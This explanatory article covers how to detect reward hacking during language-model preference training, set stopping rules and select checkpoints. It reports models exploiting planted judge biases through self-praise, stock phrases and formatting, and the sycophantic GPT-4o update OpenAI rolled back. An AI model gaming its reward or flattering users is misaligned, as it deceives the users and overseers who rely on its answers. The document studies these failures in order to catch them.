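The easiest signs to monitor are average answer length, the share of answers that reach the length limit, and the share that repeat a phrase or open with the same words. Many known exploits affect one of these numbers, including the ever longer reasoning in Gernitis's maths project and the counselling replies that began with "Okay". Simple counts would also reveal repetition and padding, two of the patterns GPT-4 identified for Miao and colleagues.

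Answer length can grow for good reasons, particularly when a model is learning to reason. Some exploits also make answers shorter. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' summarizers left out numbers. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between answer length and the likelihood of the chosen answers, so checking one may not reveal a problem in the other.

In an experiment with planted biases, Wang and colleagues tried several detectors, including a general coding agent running a Claude Haiku model. The agent took growing length as the sign of hacking in two runs, but dated the onset correctly in only one. When the judge favoured certain words, the agent chose step 150, which was within the correct range. When the judge favoured self-praise, it chose step 158, which was 302 steps too early. Stopping there would have ended the run after about a third of its useful length.

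### Testing detectors on planted biases

To measure how early or late a warning comes, researchers need to know when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues built an environment that lets them find out. It uses rubric-based training, where a language-model judge scores each answer against written criteria. One judge gives an ordinary score, which serves as the gold reward. A second judge adds 0.5 if it finds a single planted feature. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers can see the two parts separately.

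In one study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. For each task, there were four runs, each with a reward bonus for a different feature: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. In the other two, the model apparently produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

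They define the onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the planted feature have both passed their thresholds. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds, between 0.08 and 0.12 for the bonus and between 15% and 30% for the share, and took the most common result as the onset. The earliest and latest results give a range for it.

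Six detector agents then read the complete logs, which included the prompts, answers, rubrics and total score but not the separate scores. The agents could choose which steps to examine and run their own calculations. The best was a purpose-built agent using Qwen3.5-plus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the exploit, measured how common the exploit was at several steps and narrowed down when it began to spread. For comparison, a simple monitor read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

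| Planted preference and task | Onset (range) | Best agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No warning |
| Certain words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No warning |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No warning |
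| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimates fell within the range in four runs and came five or six steps early in the other two. The simple monitor missed three of the six runs. When it was also given the proxy reward, it still missed three, and its total error on the rest grew from 217 to 300 steps. Comparing answers across the run apparently matters more than seeing their scores, since a single answer that praises itself looks harmless.

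Hacking began seven times as late in the last run as in the first, although the model and training method were the same. Wang and colleagues link this to how often the planted feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. On both tasks, features that initially went with good answers led to earlier hacking, probably because training on the real task already made them more common. The number of steps that is safe for one reward is therefore a poor guide to the number that is safe for another, even on the same task.

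However, the agents made these estimates after the run, when they could work backwards from the obvious exploit at the end. A developer watching a live run has only the steps so far, and the experiment doesn't measure how many more steps an agent would need before raising an alarm. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because all six runs contained hacking. The exploits were simple, visible patterns that appeared one at a time. There would be much less visible evidence if a model gradually became more persuasive without becoming more correct.

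Hacking damaged performance in some of these runs but not all. On an instruction-following benchmark, the starting model scored 31.7, the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. On the health benchmark, the models that learned to use certain words or warm closings still finished slightly above the starting model. Quality does not necessarily peak when hacking begins, so a developer who stops then may give up further progress on the real task, though usually not much, because the ordinary score mostly levelled off or declined afterwards.

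### From published signals to a new run

Most of this evidence comes from automatic judges. Shi and colleagues measured quality with a reward model, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label hacked answers and to compare the stopped model with the others, and Wang and colleagues treated another language model's score as the truth. Five members of Wang's team also labeled 120 answers by hand, but only for the presence of the planted feature. If the judge also gives high scores to answers that use an exploit, a signal that detects the exploit looks like a false alarm, and one that misses it looks reliable. This can happen in practice. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language-model judge, the self-praising model scored 10.5, while the model trained without the planted bias scored 8.5.

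Thresholds from one run may not suit another. The best percentage of uncertain questions ranged from 3% to 10% across Nguyen and colleagues' three small models. The outlier share depends on the reward model that produces the representation, and entropy depends on the prompts and the starting model. A change of direction within a run is probably safer to act on than a threshold taken from a published experiment.

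| Signal | Cost | Best evidence | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward and training loss | None | None as a sign of the peak | The reward keeps rising, and the loss doesn't measure quality |
| DPO validation loss | Very low | Barla and colleagues found that its minimum missed the best checkpoint | Mixes confidence with ranking, and uses old answers |
| Entropy of the top ten tokens | Very low | Often turned with quality under DPO and IPO | Kept rising under the hinge loss; no tested threshold |
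| Probability mass of the top ten tokens | Very low | Shrank as quality fell under the hinge loss | Tested with few models; no tested threshold |
| Outliers in InfoRM's representation | A second reward model | Early stopping improved Llama 2 7B on two sets of prompts | Exploits that resemble the starting model's answers |
| Reward on the most uncertain questions | Very low | Best or tied in 20 of 36 comparisons on maths | Inherits every flaw in the reward |
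| Length and repetition | Very low | Visible in many known exploits | Useful growth in length; exploits that shorten answers |
| Agent that reads the training logs | About 1.7 million tokens per run, or 5 cents at the prices Wang and colleagues paid | Dated the onset within or near the correct range in six runs | Tested only afterwards, on simple exploits, without measuring false alarms |

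## Deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

A developer who saves checkpoints during training can decide when to stop separately from which model to keep. Training past the peak then wastes compute, but it harms the released model only if the developer keeps the wrong checkpoint. A developer who saves only the final model has to stop at the right point, and stopping too early usually harms the model less than stopping too late.

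### Four rules for ending a run

The simplest rule is to train for a fixed number of steps. This needs no measurements during the run and suits a developer repeating a familiar recipe with small changes. It transfers badly to a new reward, since the onset of hacking varied sevenfold in the experiments with planted biases.

A KL limit ends the run once the model has moved a set distance from the reference policy, which allows for runs that learn at different speeds. But some runs never reach the limit. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reinforcement learning run on a 70-billion-parameter model whose divergence stayed well below 1 throughout, probably because of a low learning rate. A limit of several nats would never have ended that run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes replacing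 the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps. With such resets, the developer has to apply the limit to divergence from the original model.

Under a patience rule, the developer decides when to stop based on checkpoint quality. They score checkpoints at regular intervals with a measure not used in training, stop after k declines in a row, and keep the highest-scoring checkpoint.

The last option is to train well past the suspected peak and choose a checkpoint afterwards. This takes the most compute, but seeing the whole curve can show the developer whether a dip was noise or the start of a long decline. The same judges can also compare all the checkpoints on the same prompts. The extra training is most practical with DPO. In a comparison in *Tulu 3*, a DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two.

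### Stopping after two declines

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested a patience rule with k = 2 in a simulation of a shared computing cluster. Of the 200 simulated training jobs, 80% were RLHF runs and the rest were DPO and LoRA jobs. In about 60% of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others it kept improving. The rule saw a noisy quality score after every 15% of an RLHF run. The researchers compared it with a fixed stopping point and with a rule that stops when the training loss levels off:

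| Rule | Stopped runs that were hacking (precision) | Hacking runs that were stopped (recall) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 65% of the planned steps | 57% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 57% | 38% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two declines | 98% | 99% | 1.5% |

The false-positive rates look low because they appear to include the DPO and LoRA jobs among the healthy runs. The fixed rule's reported rate is 64.5%, but it stopped every healthy RLHF run. The patience rule's rate among healthy RLHF runs works out to about 2.3%, which is still very good.

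The rule is slow to stop a run because it needs two bad scores after the peak. It saved only 10% of the planned compute with a score after every 15% of the run, and 24% with a score after every 5%. When k was raised to 4, the rule stopped only 2 of 200 jobs, since most runs ended before four declines could occur.

It also depends on a fairly precise score. The simulated falls after the peak were between 0.10 and 0.30. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision was 91% and recall 89%. At 0.12, they dropped to 81% and 70%.

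Healthy runs in the simulation never levelled off for long, but real ones often do, and a plateau produces many false alarms. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently, the score has a 77% chance of falling twice in a row at some point. Requiring three declines in a row reduces the chance to 23%. Stopping on a false alarm does no harm if the plateau is permanent, but it may end a run that would have improved again. A more reliable rule would also require the score to be clearly below its best value, for example by two standard errors.

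The score is the larger difference between the simulation and practice. Zhang and colleagues gave the rule a score made of true quality plus random noise, so their 98% figure applies only to a developer who already has a trustworthy measure of quality. They say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records.

### Finding an independent judge

A judge is useful for stopping and selection only if its mistakes differ from those of the proxy. The easiest way to get such a judge is to train a second reward model on labels that weren't used to train the proxy. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an early example from Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's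 score no longer came with gains in the other's.

Splitting the data between two reward models leaves each with half, and both still share any bias in the labels, as members of an ensemble do. A growing gap between their scores is a good reason to stop, but agreement is weak evidence that quality is still rising. The second reward model is more independent if its labels come from different people or cover answers from the model being trained.

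A language model can judge every checkpoint at low cost, and a developer can reduce some of its biases. When DeepSeek used its own model to label training pairs, it had the model judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, averaged the verdicts and dropped pairs without a clear difference. In its evaluations of chat quality, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary of each answer, to limit the advantage of longer answers. These steps don't help with unidentified biases, such as the one that let the self-praising model gain points on Arena-Hard.

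People can notice faults that no one thought to measure, but they are slow, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that a persuasive model can mislead them when they hurry. Human review therefore works best when people judge only a few candidate checkpoints and have enough time to check the facts.

Benchmarks with checkable answers can help detect over-training when used alongside any of these judges. In one DeepSeek experiment, the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming problems from Codeforces. Code tests can't measure helpfulness, but a persuasive tone doesn't affect their results.

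### How many comparisons a decision needs

Suppose that, in the long run, judges would prefer checkpoint A to checkpoint B in 55% of comparisons. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, using a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. With p as the true preference rate, the number of comparisons needed is:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

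The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For p = 0.55, n is about 780. Ties don't count, so if judges call 30% of the pairs equal, the developer needs about 1,120 pairs. If each comparison takes three minutes, the time Wen, Zhong and colleagues allowed per answer, 780 comparisons take 39 hours.

Few developers can afford that for every pair of checkpoints, and fortunately they don't need to. Take a reinforcement learning run that follows the curve from Gao and colleagues, with no KL penalty, and suppose that its best checkpoint beats the reference policy in 70% of comparisons. If we treat the gold reward as a Bradley-Terry strength, we can calculate how hard it is to tell later checkpoints from the best one:

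| Steps relative to the peak | Share of peak gain kept | Best checkpoint's win rate over this one | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 97% | 50.6% | 52,000 |
| 1.5 times | 89% | 52.3% | 3,700 |
| 2 times | 61% | 58.1% | 300 |
| 3 times | −30% | 75.0% | 30 |

A few hundred comparisons are enough to detect serious over-training, and an overshoot too small to detect does little harm. A developer should therefore spread the comparisons over widely spaced checkpoints rather than try to rank neighbouring ones. The same applies to choosing how far to interpolate the weights back toward their starting values.

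### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also biases that win rate upward. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50% against a common baseline, and a judge compares 400 answers from each. Each measured win rate then has a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured win rate will average about 53.8%, with the extra 3.8 points due entirely to chance. With 50 checkpoints, the average overestimate would be 5.6 points.

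These figures assume independent errors. If every checkpoint answers the same prompts, part of the error is shared and cancels when we compare them. If half the variance is shared, the winner's lead over the others shrinks to 2.7 points, so using the same prompts is an easy improvement.

Noise also limits the gain from selection when the checkpoints do differ. Suppose their true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, 1 / (1 + 2.5²), or 14%, of the winner's apparent lead is real. The winner looks 4.1 points better than the average checkpoint but is really 0.6 points better. Four times as many comparisons would raise the real gain to 1.0 points, and a perfect judge would raise it to 1.5.

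Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 real training runs. They split each set of test questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the final one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other.

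In 60 of the mathematics runs, raising the number of validation examples from 32 to about 310 improved the selected checkpoints' accuracy on independent test questions by only 0.32 points. Even then, the researchers could not establish that the selected checkpoints were better than the final ones. In the 75 runs, checkpoints chosen for the lowest validation loss scored 0.76 points lower than the final checkpoints.

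This doesn't mean that developers should keep the final checkpoint in preference training. Chang and colleagues studied ordinary supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, where the last checkpoint was about as good as any. After overoptimization, the last checkpoint may be far worse than the best one, so even a noisy judge can help. But Chang and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust small gains, and so are those of Nguyen and colleagues. With one of Nguyen and colleagues' models, choosing by validation reward gave an average accuracy of 52.5% on a small set of competition problems, against 47.5% for the last checkpoint, but the standard deviation for the chosen checkpoints was 13.9 points across the three training seeds.

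Chang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, which keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. It did about as well as choosing by accuracy. It would be risky in preference training, because once most checkpoints use an exploit, the most common answer contains it.

A developer with few evaluation prompts can split them repeatedly instead of once. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used 200 random splits of 100 prompts, each time picking the best of eight checkpoints on 50 prompts and scoring it on the other 50. It kept the training step that was picked most often. The scores on the unused halves give a fairer estimate of quality than the scores used to pick the checkpoint, and how often each step is picked shows how stable the choice is.

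### How selection turns a judge into a proxy

Fresh prompts remove the luck from selection but not the judge's biases. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is best-of-n applied to models instead of answers, so it favours whatever the judge overrates. A single choice among ten checkpoints has little of this effect, but developers tend to use the same judge to choose the dataset, the learning rate, the reward model and the checkpoint. Three successive choices among ten options can amount to choosing one model out of a thousand. Part of the final model's score then comes from the judge's mistakes, even though the judge never supplied a training reward.

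The usual protection is a test that is not used for any of these choices. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six checkpoints on 150 development items, fixed its choice, and only then ran the final evaluation on 945 other items. *Tulu 3* did this for a whole project, using 12 benchmarks during development and keeping another 7, with separately designed tasks, for the finished models.

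A final test gives a fair estimate of the chosen model's quality as long as nobody uses the result to choose another. If a developer sees the result and then tests the next checkpoint, the final test has become another development set. It is better to decide beforehand what result would block the release, so that the result is a simple yes or no. The test also needs new prompts and a different kind of judge. If a language model chose the checkpoint, that model will probably approve it again, so people should make the final judgment.

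### What laboratories report doing

DeepSeek limited only the learned part of the reward to a fixed number of steps. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps. It used rewards from programs that check answers throughout, but added general instructions and rewards from preference models only for the last 400 steps. DeepSeek explains that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, and cites the fall in Codeforces performance. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

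*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't explain how the company chose 400 steps, so the number is of little use to others. The order of the training phases is easier to copy. Training that relies on exact checks can run for a long time first, followed by a short final phase that adjusts the model to human preferences and leaves it little time to exploit the reward model.

In the final stage of training, the *Tulu 3* team chose a checkpoint after each run, and at all three model sizes they kept one from before the end. This stage rewarded correct answers and following precise instructions. They evaluated the model every 100 steps, or every 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, they picked the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval, a test of instruction following.

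MATH and IFEval both measure skills that the reward had trained, so they could reveal little about damage to other skills. The chosen 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the DPO model it started from on MATH (43.7% versus 42.0%) and IFEval (82.4% versus 81.1%), but lower on safety (85.5% versus 87.2%). Some other runs scored up to 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other measures, and the team did not choose them.

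For Olmo 3, a later model family from the same institute, the developers found that early stopping matters for DPO. They therefore trained for one epoch on preference datasets of different sizes and picked the best candidates with a suite of benchmarks (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They then asked each candidate a series of open-ended questions and read the answers, a procedure known as a vibe test. If the learning rate decays over each run, training separate runs has an advantage over interrupting one long run, because every candidate finishes its own schedule.

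The same team found that it had stopped reinforcement learning too early. It released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps, then continued the run to 2,300 steps, where limited compute forced it to stop. The score on IFBench, another test of following instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%, and performance had not fully levelled off. Most of the training data had checkable answers, although a language model judged the general chat. Stopping at a point suited to a learned preference reward would have missed much of this improvement.

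In the version of the 32-billion-parameter model without long reasoning, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3% to 57.9%, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat answers, from 69.7% to 59.8%. No single checkpoint is best for both, so a developer who chooses by an average has to decide how heavily to weight mathematics and chat, preferably before seeing the scores.

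*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, is unusually open about the team's rule for choosing a checkpoint and about breaking it. Before the trial runs, the team decided that a checkpoint would be eligible only if its translation quality stayed close to that of an earlier checkpoint, its tool use did not get worse, and it passed a set of questions about its identity and about users in crisis. They would then take the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score.

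No checkpoint qualified under the rule the team had written in advance. Those from step 700 onward failed only one item, in which a user falsely claims that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. The team waived that item, which was visibly an exception because the rule already existed. It chose step 700 as the finalist and listed the failure among the model's known faults. It fixed this choice before generating any answers to a sealed set of prompts.

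Keeping the earliest checkpoint within a margin of the best score is a sensible way to handle noise. If two checkpoints have similar scores, the earlier one has had less time to exploit the proxy, and possibly the judge's errors too. *Allspark* (2026) also keeps the earlier checkpoint, but only in an exact tie. Its development set has 128 questions per subject, so one more correct answer adds 0.8 points, while the standard error can be as large as 4.4 points. A margin closer to the standard error would select the earlier checkpoint more often.

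If more training follows, the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score may not be the best one to keep. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared fine-tuning a model for 8 and 16 epochs before reinforcement learning. The 16-epoch checkpoint solved more problems at first, but its reinforcement learning run eventually collapsed. The paper attributes this partly to overfitting to the model that had written the training examples. A short trial of the next training stage may be more informative than another benchmark.

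### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It had reviewed the update with automatic evaluations, safety tests, conversations between expert testers and the model, and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI released the update because its scores were good, and later called this decision "the wrong call."

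The A/B test was not fully independent of the training reward. It measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of feedback. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, flattery raises both the reward and the test result. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

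OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The testers hadn't been told to look for it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI training, estimates that a pre-release review produces hundreds of signals. It also says that models often seem odd during development and that the cause can be very hard to diagnose. A vague doubt from a few people is easy to dismiss in those circumstances.

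Developers can turn a vague doubt about a model into a specific test. If testers dislike the model's tone, the developer could write 300 prompts in which users state mistaken opinions or describe rash plans, then have careful judges compare the old and new models' answers. Three hundred comparisons are enough to detect a preference of about 58% to 42%. A few days of this testing would have been a small delay for an update to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

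OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an optional early test phase for some updates. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI describes one case in which the testers were right but doesn't report how often they object to updates that turn out well, so we don't know how many good updates would be blocked by always heeding them.

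OpenAI limited the damage because it could still restore the previous version. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.
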